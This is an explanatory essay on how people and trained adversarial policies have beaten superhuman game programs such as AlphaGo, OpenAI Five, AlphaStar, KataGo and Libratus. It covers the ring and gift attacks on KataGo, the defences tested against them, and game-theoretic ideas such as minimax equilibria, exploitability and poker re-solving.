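At move 78 of game four, Lee Sedol wedged a stone between AlphaGo's in the centre. Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not foreseen it at all. DeepMind put the odds of a human playing this move at about one in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 in game two. AlphaGo answered badly while estimating its chance of winning at 70 percent. At move 87 the estimate plunged, and the program played a run of very poor moves. Lee took the lead at move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180, when its estimate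 had fallen below 20 percent.

Ormerod suggested that the search had discarded the important line early because it looked unpromising. A low prior probability can make the search overlook a move in this way, but that explains only part of the failure. Once the stone was on the board, its prior probability no longer mattered because AlphaGo was searching from the position that contained it. AlphaGo still chose the wrong reply and overestimated its chances for several more moves. The larger failure was therefore in evaluating the resulting position. The move would have been much less useful against a program that evaluated that position correctly, even if it was just as unexpected.

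In the fifth game, Lee tried a strategy similar to the one he had won with, and he took the lead when AlphaGo made a mistake in a corner. Michael Redmond, a professional commentator, thought it had perhaps missed a standard sequence that people learn. AlphaGo recovered, defended against two desperate late moves, and won.

No professional beat AlphaGo again after Lee's win with move 78. A later version won 60 online games against leading professionals around New Year 2017 without losing any, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

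### Opening the game to the public

A match against one champion tests only a few of the strategies people might try. OpenAI ran a broader test in 2019 with OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters fight over a map that each side sees only in part. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that had trained for ten months by self-play and drew each action directly from its policy, without search.

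OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. Its developers then opened it to the public for four days to learn whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42.

In calculating the 99.4 percent win rate, OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes right after the two sides had picked their characters. The system lost about one in a hundred of the games that people finished. Players also had less room to invent strategies, because the match used 17 of the game's 117 characters and left out items that let a player control several units at once.

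Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins, so 13 were repeat wins. Luck would rarely produce that many repeats when the system lost only one game in 173, unless the winners played very many games. Presumably, some teams had found an approach that worked more than once or were much better than the rest. The public still did not beat the system consistently, even though it had no search to correct its policy and any team could return with a new idea.

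StarCraft II, a war game that two players fight in real time, offers a clearer example of a repeatable tactic. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games against professionals and lost one. The loss came in January 2019, in a live game against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who had lost to AlphaStar 5–0 a few weeks earlier. He flew a transport carrying two heavy units into the back of AlphaStar's base, and the program turned its whole army around to deal with them. He lifted the units out when the army arrived and brought them back once it left. While AlphaStar's army went back and forth, he built a stronger one and won.

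StarCraft players often harass each other's bases, so the tactic wasn't new. AlphaStar lost because it kept responding in the same ineffective way. MaNa was also facing a newly trained version that had to move a camera around the map as people do, so the game doesn't show whether the tactic would have beaten the versions that had won the ten games. DeepMind later trained AlphaStar against opponents meant to find such weaknesses.

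### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. The handicap gave Shin a head start worth about 18 points and an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. The result was still unexpected, because most people in Go considered the contest with machines long over. Before the match, many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones.

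Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. The plan failed at KataGo's second move in the first game, when it approached his corner stone from three spaces away instead of making a usual move. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin thought the move might have been a one-point mistake, yet it made his month of preparation useless. He resigned when he was almost 29 points behind. The machine had thrown its human opponent off balance with a slightly inferior move, the tactic that advocates of surprise recommend using against machines.

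The second game opened with a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo chose it, while Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) says Shin chose it to leave the program less room to catch up. Shin played the sequence without error. Later he cut a large white group in two, won the fight that followed, and finished 4.5 points ahead. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), an interview after the match, he said he would have played more safely if he had known how far ahead he was.

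Shin won the third game by 11.5 points with calm territorial play, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent. He told Seoul Shinmun that he had set out to exploit KataGo's habit of always playing the move it rates best. It takes no desperate risks when it is behind, which is a disadvantage in a game it can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he used the ring-shaped groups that much weaker players have used to beat KataGo. He relied on knowing how the program would behave and mostly played good, ordinary Go.

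KataGo would probably have won all three games against the best human if they had started level. It began each game 18 points behind. In the first it turned that deficit into a lead of almost 29 points, in the second it made up roughly 14 points, and in the third roughly 7. Comparing points this way is crude, because a player with a lead gives up points for safety, but Shin also calls winning an even game against KataGo impossible.

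The margin looks smaller than the talk of six stones implied, at least under the match conditions. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours for each game. The match was also only three games long, and a player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win such a series about one time in five. Shin had never beaten KataGo with two stones in practice, even at weaker settings, and after the match he would not claim that he could do it consistently.

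### Which surprises worked, and which ones people remember

In these cases, how unusual a move was poorly predicted whether it would beat a machine. Kasparov's openings and Lee's odd fourth stone were unusual and gained nothing. The chess specialists' slow plans and MaNa's raids were familiar to any strong player, and they won because they exploited a weakness that the program could not correct during the game. Lee's move 78 was both unexpected and effective, but he managed this only once.

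Access to the program also mattered. Kramnik practised for months on a frozen copy, and Shin spent months studying KataGo, which anyone can download. Kasparov had no such access and had to guess how his opponent would play. A weakness lasted until the program changed or, in chess, for as long as the whole generation of programs shared it. The weakness in closed positions lasted for decades, while the one Lee found lasted a single game.

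A few famous upsets make surprise look more reliable than it was. Go players know Lee's move 78, but hardly anyone retells his failed attempts in the other four games. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games* describes a program for Honor of Kings, a team game similar to Dota 2, that played 642,047 games against strong members of the public in 2020. The program won 97.7 percent of them, and people won the other 14,767. Someone who saw only those human wins could think the program was easy to beat.

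The record is also biased in the other direction, because people stopped trying to beat the machines. IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue, sponsors lost interest in chess matches against computers after 2006, and the public could play OpenAI Five for only four days. A lack of recent upsets is therefore weaker evidence of strength than it seems. KataGo had been beating everyone for about three years before researchers trained a program to look for its weaknesses, and that program found one that amateurs could learn to use.

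## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

The program that exposed KataGo's weakness is an *adversarial policy*, trained only to beat one particular system, called the victim, and not to play well in general. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The policy won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human, but lost easily to a novice. This result is the strongest support for the idea that a strategy outside a machine's experience can defeat it.

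### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues took the strongest KataGo network of the time and froze it so that it could not learn from its losses. The adversary could query the network about any position, as often as it needed, but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The researchers trained the adversary by adapting KataGo's own training method, self-play. In self-play, a program plays a copy of itself, so its search uses its own policy to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy instead, so it explored the moves KataGo was likely to make, including mistakes. Training used only the adversary's moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

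The adversary's network started out random and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first trained against an old, weak version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and then to the latest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. It could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method teaches a network to predict extra facts about each game, such as which player will own each point at the end.

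The first resulting attack exploited little more than a scoring loophole. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo was trained on, a player gets no points for an empty area that also borders enemy stones, even stones that cannot survive. The adversary secured one corner, left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's own. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

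The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, which produced a completely different attack. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100 graphics card. That is roughly 14 percent of the computing that went into KataGo.

### The ring

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

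*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from 2023, gives the attack as a recipe for strong amateurs:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it. The surrounding stones will join up into a ring.
3. Meanwhile, loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it cannot connect to the rest of the board.
4. Fill the ring's liberties. The program will mostly play elsewhere, and eventually the whole ring comes off the board.

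The ring is usually so large that its loss decides the game. KataGo could save it at many points, often with a move that a weak human player would find. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and then drops sharply, often a single move before the capture. By then the ring may have been impossible to save for many moves, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website.

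Search helps KataGo surprisingly little. The researchers' "cyclic adversary" won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It won 82 percent when KataGo used a million visits and 72 percent at ten million, but these two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, while the adversary used 600 visits per move. Giving the adversary more visits did not help it, which suggests that it wins by exploiting the flaw rather than by looking further ahead.

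The cyclic adversary wins without being good at Go. Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's record of games played by people. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage because it predicted his replies as if he were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed the result, since the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo.

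Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs built on AlphaZero's design. A player that loses to a novice should win no games against such programs, yet the adversary won some even though it was predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponent. KataGo's developer entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. Wang and colleagues also cite independent work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero. It won 90 percent of games when the replica did not search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits.

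### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, without computer help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about amateur 6 dan, comparable to an international master in chess. No one of that level would expect to win even one game against KataGo by ordinary means.

*Human games* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS, an online Go server, against the strongest program available there, which ran a customised KataGo. In the fifteenth he captured the ring as usual, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

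He also beat the KGS program after giving it nine stones, a head start so large that a professional who received it would almost never lose to anyone. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones in his match with KataGo. The programs and conditions were different, but the gap gives some idea of how much more the ring mattered than playing strength.

Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, and FineArt, a strong program from the Chinese company Tencent. For a while, then, the claim was true of Go in practice, because a good amateur who knew this attack could beat programs that no champion could beat.

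### Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games, from mid-December 2022, in positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a KataGo network playing without search beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. With only 32 visits of search, it won all 50 games.

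Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 percent more training, against networks that had been trained on rings. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The attack still used a ring but was carried out slightly differently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with the first, followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with a systematic test of three defences. They did not require perfect play. A robust program should avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and beating it should take a lot of computing power.

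#### Practice on hand-made positions

The first defence was KataGo's own, tested on networks from December 2023 and May 2024 that had received more than twice as much training on rings. The original adversary no longer won any games. Training the adversary further brought its win rate back to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence had.

That figure does not hold at every level of search. One retrained adversary won 65 percent of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it won 27 percent at 65,536 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from that attack to its training. Another adversary, which builds a bigger, oblong ring, still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

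Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that don't use rings. They took an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to build rings and trained it against the December network. It learned what they call the *gift attack*. For no apparent reason, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's plain-language account, explains that KataGo cannot recapture because that would repeat an earlier position, which the *superko* rule forbids. The adversary then also makes the next move there, and a dead group comes back to life.

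The gift adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 or so at which this network becomes superhuman, and training it took 6 percent as much compute as training the victim. The adversary does much worse when KataGo searches more. The victim's mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, its network receives a list of the moves those rules forbid, and the gift would gain it nothing even if recapturing were legal. Pelrine won a game by hand against this network when it played without search, apparently with the same idea, but the method requires more precision as the program searches more, and people find it hard to learn.

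#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defence round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. That 18 percent was far more than the fraction of a percent in the official training.

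With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play terrible Go. The last adversary in the series, which had used 26 percent as much computing as the final KataGo, still beat it in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also wanted an attacker that had not taken part in the arms race, so they trained one from the early version without rings. It had no access to the intermediate KataGos but still learned a ring attack, now with a long, thin ring and many of its own stones one move from capture. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent as much computing as the victim.

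At 4,096 visits the new adversary won only 4 percent of its games, and further training did not help. A third adversary, started from the original ring attack, found another variant and got stuck in the same way. Against the undefended KataGo, by contrast, an adversary that had learned to win at low visits soon won at high visits too. The arms race did make the program harder to beat when it had time to search, and an opponent with only the new adversary's compute would have had little success against it at 4,096 visits. An attack that used more compute still won 42 percent of its games.

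#### A different kind of network

The third defence was to replace the network with a *vision transformer*. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used *convolutional* networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. A ring can stretch across most of the board, so these networks may have trouble recognising one. In a vision transformer, every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer.

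Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer entirely on games it played against itself. By their estimate, it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained version of the cyclic adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played this kind of network, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

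The table collects the main results. Visits are the victim's, per move.

| Victim | Attack | Visits | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022 | original ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo of 2022 | original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
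| KataGo of May 2024 | bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | long, thin ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks would look like minor variations to a Go player, who would defend against one as easily as another. A human expert could carry out several of them by hand against the defended programs.

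#### The newest networks

Nobody appears to have published an attack on the KataGo networks of 2025 or 2026. The most recent network with a published attack is from May 2024. Since then, according to KataGo's training log, the first official release with transformer models came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformers in late August. The strongest network in the public run is now a transformer.

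The vision transformer experiment gives no reason to expect that changing the network alone will remove the weakness. But that program had not been trained on rings and had far less training overall than KataGo, so we can infer little from its defeat about how the new networks would do. Testing them would take the hundreds or thousands of GPU-days that the earlier attacks used. Until someone does that, the absence of a known attack is weak evidence that the new networks are safe.

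### Why does the ring work?

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network can count the liberties of a large group only by passing messages from stone to stone. Suppose four stones stand in a line and each has one liberty of its own. The count starts at one with the first stone and rises by one at each stone after it, reaching the correct total of four at the last.

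Now bend the line into a closed loop, so that the fourth stone also touches the first. It passes on its four, the first stone adds its own liberty again and reports five, and the count keeps growing with each lap. A ring with four liberties can then look as if it had eight or twelve, and a group with twelve liberties is in no hurry to defend itself. (Real rings are much bigger. A tiny one causes no trouble, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such shapes are common.)

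A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That is harder to learn and rarely helps, since large vulnerable rings arise in fewer than one in a thousand games by the developer's estimate. He was over 70 percent confident that this explanation, a convolutional network combined with scarce data, is broadly right even if the details are wrong.

He had some evidence, because the misjudgement usually disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded and the liberties much as they were. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. A runaway count could produce this pattern,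 but so could other errors, and nobody seems to have traced the calculation itself.

The vision transformer's results are evidence against the part of this explanation that blames convolution. The transformer does not need to relay information from point to point along a chain, yet it still misjudged rings, even on small 11 by 11 boards. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they say a much deeper transformer might do better.

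The type of network may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that mixes in transformer layers. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions, taken from the adversary's games, in which the ring was already on the board. The adversary succeeded in 70 percent of games against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. But it did not train against either network, and retraining restored its success against every other defence.

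#### Is self-play to blame?

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself, which match its strength and evaluate positions the same way, has little reason to explore unusual plans. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, so their games will never expose the error.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues complicates the self-play explanation, because their two networks learned from human games instead. The training data was a million games between strong amateurs on Tygem, an online server. The convolutional network still evaluated doomed rings as alive and lost most of its games to the adversary. Both networks were small and much weaker than KataGo, so some of the losses may have been due to generally weaker play. But if self-play were the only cause, a network trained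 on human games should have evaluated the rings better. Large rings are about as rare in human games as in self-play, and they appear in top professional play only once every few years.

So the more likely cause is a lack of examples, which self-play doesn't correct. That fits the fact that a little practice worked against the original attack, but it doesn't explain why so much practice failed against the variants.

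KataGo's developer explained in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that rings come in an enormous number of kinds. The ring may or may not have an eye, and the eye may be large or small. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture a third group outside it. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces millions of them, and what the network learns from them carries over poorly to rings. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the program gets wrong, so training the program against that adversary fixes that kind but not the others.

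Later versions of KataGo kept beating the earlier adversaries in the arms race, presumably because their training data still included the old games. The new attacks succeeded because they were unfamiliar to the program. This counts against another suggestion, that the program might forget old lessons as it learned new ones. One commenter on the 2023 explainer imagined a KataGo that learns to avoid rings in the top left corner, forgets this when it learns to avoid them in the top right, and repeats the cycle forever.

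#### Could more search see it coming?

The program's search might also not go deep enough to reach the collapse. The old chess programs had this problem, and a commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested it as an explanation for the newer Go attacks.

It does not fit the gift attack. KataGo's developer examined the network's raw output and found a blind spot two or three moves deep, in both the policy and the value estimate. Changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The same shape appears in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and superko changes the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions. Because the refutation is short, a modest amount of search finds it.

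The search horizon partly explains why KataGo loses rings. More search makes KataGo harder to beat and its judgement of the critical positions more accurate, but the capture may be dozens of moves away. Until a line of search gets close to the capture, the value estimate still rates the ring as safe, so a move that defends it looks like a wasted turn and gets few visits. This is why even ten million visits did not save the program. It doesn't explain why the network misjudges the ring in the first place, when an amateur can see that the ring is in trouble by counting its liberties, without looking that far ahead.

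### Who found the winning strategy?

KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts constantly practised against it and used it to analyse their games. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the ring attack or exploited the passing loophole before their work. Players knew that large rings could die, since it occasionally happened in professional games, but apparently no one had connected this to how the programs evaluate them.

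A program found the winning strategy under conditions that human challengers rarely get. Its opponent could not learn from defeat, and the program could look up how that opponent would respond to any position. It could also practise on a series of weaker versions of the opponent and lose as many games as necessary. Lee Sedol, by contrast, played five games against AlphaGo and had no copy to practise on.

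Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about who should get the credit. One side held that the headline was misleading because people were only executing a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found at considerable expense. The explainer's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time and nobody says the computer won, because a player wins by knowing something the opponent doesn't, wherever that knowledge came from.

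Pelrine showed that a person can beat a superhuman program, winning repeatedly and without help during the games. But these games count against the idea that human originality will find the way to do so, because people could get the program for free for three years and did not find it.

Pelrine deserves credit for more than executing the adversary's strategy. The adversary he learned from won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a program it had not trained on, while Pelrine won six of nine. Nine games is a small sample, and the search settings may have differed, but he probably did better because he understood the idea behind the attack. The adversary had learned which moves work against KataGo, and Leela Zero kept replying in ways it had not predicted. Pelrine knew that Leela Zero would neglect a surrounded ring, and he could adapt the rest of his play to its replies.

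## Can a planner be protected against strategies nobody has thought of?

KataGo's developers repaired the ring weakness by training on rings, but attackers then found other ways to beat it. A defence built from known attacks always lags behind new ones. Game theory offers another kind of protection. In a large class of two-player games, there is a way of playing that guarantees at least a fixed average result against any opponent. A planner that played this way would have that guarantee even against strategies nobody had thought of.

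### The minimax theorem

The guarantee applies to *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker are all zero-sum. John von Neumann proved the central result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. A strategy, in his sense, is a complete plan for every situation that can arise, and it may include random choices. Write V(μ, ν) for the first player's average result when the first player follows strategy μ and the second follows ν. For every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options,

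max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of V(μ, ν)

On the left, the first player must announce a strategy, and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent must announce first. Without random choices, announcing first is often a handicap, since anyone who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors will meet paper. The theorem shows that this handicap disappears when players can randomise. A player who announces "each option with probability one third" gives the opponent no advantage, because the opponent still can't tell which option comes next.

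The number on both sides of the equation is the *value* of the game. An *equilibrium strategy* for the first player reaches the maximum on the left, so it secures at least the value, on average, against every opponent. The minimum covers every strategy that the rules allow, including those nobody has thought of, so a new strategy cannot push the first player's average result below the value. This guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the whole plan in advance.

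The guarantee applies to average results, so an equilibrium player still loses individual hands and games. The guaranteed average can also be poor. For example, a chess player who starts without a queen presumably loses even with an equilibrium strategy.

### Measuring the gap

*Exploitability* is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. If v is the value of the game, the exploitability of a strategy μ is

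v − min over ν of V(μ, ν)

A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the value of the game is 0.

| Opponent always plays | Average result of the 40/30/30 mix | Average result of the even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.1 | 0 |
| Scissors | +0.1 | 0 |

An opponent who always plays paper wins the 40 percent of games in which the player chooses rock and loses the 30 percent in which the player chooses scissors, so the player loses an average of 0.1 a game. An opponent who mixes moves gets an average of the three rows, which can't exceed 0.1. The exploitability of the 40/30/30 mix is therefore 0.1, and that of the even mix is zero.

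The even mix of rock, paper and scissors is safe, but it can't take advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it only breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the habit and switched to paper would win every game. Always playing paper, however, has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because no choice is a mistake against the even mix. In poker, folding the best hand loses money even against an opponent who isn't looking for mistakes.

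The example also explains how KataGo could be so strong and yet so easy to exploit. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy exists, but KataGo only approximates one. If the 40/30/30 player entered a tournament where everyone else played the even mix, it would break even against all of them, and nobody could detect its weakness from the results. Likewise, KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents are weak evidence of how it would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

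### Computing an equilibrium for poker

Poker is a good test because hidden cards make it useful to play unpredictably. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, and one who bluffs too often loses money to opponents who call. An equilibrium strategy mixes bluffs and strong-hand bets in proportions that keep the opponent from gaining by calling more or less often.

The standard way to compute such a mix is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides of the game repeatedly. For each action, it keeps a running total of regret, which is how much better it would have done by taking that action instead. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

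Suppose that in the first round of rock-paper-scissors the program plays rock and its opponent plays paper, so the program loses 1 point. Paper would have drawn, so its regret for not playing paper is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret for not playing scissors is 2. In the next round it chooses in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. The opponent adjusts in the same way. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all rounds approach one third for each option.

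In poker, the program keeps these totals for every decision point, which is a combination of its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It weights each total by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead there, ignoring whether its own strategy would. This counterfactual weighting teaches the program what to do in positions it currently avoids. If neither side's average regret per round exceeds ε, then neither side's average strategy has an exploitability above 2ε.

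The difficulty is that some games are too large to solve directly. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, give figures for two versions of two-player Texas hold'em. The limit version, where the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 10^13 decision points, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015. The no-limit version, where a player can bet any amount, has about 10^161. Programs for no-limit poker therefore first solve a much smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. They then use its solution, called a blueprint, as a guide to playing the real game.

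### A bet the program has never considered

The blueprint doesn't include a response to a bet size that the small game leaves out, so a human opponent can create a situation the program wasn't trained on just by betting an unusual amount. Until 2017, the usual remedy was to round the bet to a size in the small game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of a program that treats a $150 bet as $200.

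Suppose the pot holds $200 and the program folds half the time against a $200 bet. An opponent who bluffs with $200 wins the pot half the time and loses the bet half the time, so he breaks even. If he bets $150 instead and the program rounds that up to $200, it still folds half the time, but each failed bluff loses him only $150. He now makes an average of $25 per bluff and can repeat it indefinitely.

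When an opponent made an unfamiliar bet, Brown and Sandholm's poker program Libratus built the part of the game that followed the bet and solved it during play. Chess programs do something similar at every move, but hidden cards make this much harder in poker.

Brown and Sandholm explain why with a toy game. One player looks at a coin and can either sell it or challenge the other player to guess which side is up. Selling earns her 50 cents if the coin shows heads and costs her 50 cents if it shows tails. If she challenges, she wins a dollar when the guess is wrong and loses a dollar when it is right. The guesser does best to say heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters, which holds the first player to an average of zero. Swapping the sale prices changes the best mix to three quarters heads and one quarter tails. The guesser's best strategy therefore depends on the sale prices,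 even though the guesser acts only when the coin isn't sold.

A poker program faces the same problem after a strange bet. The right reply depends on which hands the opponent would make that bet with, which in turn depends on what those hands could have earned otherwise. The obvious shortcut is to assume that the opponent has been following the blueprint up to now. An opponent who knows this can exploit it. In one of Brown and Sandholm's tests, solving parts of the game under this assumption raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as poker's unit of account.)

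Libratus used a safer method. In the part of the game it was solving, it gave the opponent an extra choice for every hand she might hold. She could play on after the strange bet, or leave and collect what that hand would have been worth if she had stuck to familiar bets. Solving this enlarged game pushes the program towards a reply that makes the strange bet no better than a familiar one, whatever the opponent holds.

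The amounts she could collect were only estimates, so the method does not give a complete guarantee for unfamiliar bets. For one version of the method, in games where all actions are public, Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that re-solving could have achieved. The estimates can be good even when the blueprint is poor. In one cut-down form of poker, solving a simplified game 0.02 percent of the full size gave an estimate of 35 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the second player's winnings under perfect play, compared with a true value of 37.

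Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of re-solving in a small poker game with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the whole pot. They left the three-quarter bet out of the program's simplified version of the game and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win by using it. The opponent could win 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the program used a leading method of rounding, and 119 when it used the best form of re-solving. For comparison, a player who folds every hand in ordinary two-player hold'em loses 750.

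In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The players split a $200,000 prize pool according to how well each did, which gave them a reason to play their best. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, a margin that luck is very unlikely to explain. According to GeekWire, it was ahead of each player individually.

The players had good conditions for finding a weakness by experiment, since they could bet any amount and had nearly three weeks to try things out. But Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus used its opponents' play to repair possible weaknesses during the competition. Libratus also re-solved the game only from the third of the four betting rounds onwards and relied on its prepared strategy before that. *Depth-Limited Solving* later made re-solving practical in the early rounds too. The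 match therefore shows that four experts could not find a lasting weakness in a program that was being repaired as they played. Libratus could still have been considerably exploitable in the full game, which is far too large for an exact calculation.

### Training against a population

CFR needs a list of decision points, which nobody can write down for a video game. Researchers instead try to approach an equilibrium by training networks against a varied set of opponents. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it would switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and be no harder to beat than when it started.

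*Policy-space response oracles*, a method from 2017, keeps every policy it trains. At each step, all the policies collected so far play each other, and the researchers calculate an equilibrium mix of them. They then train a new policy to beat that mix and add it to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock gains paper, then scissors. The equilibrium mix is then one third each, and the process stops because no new policy can beat it.

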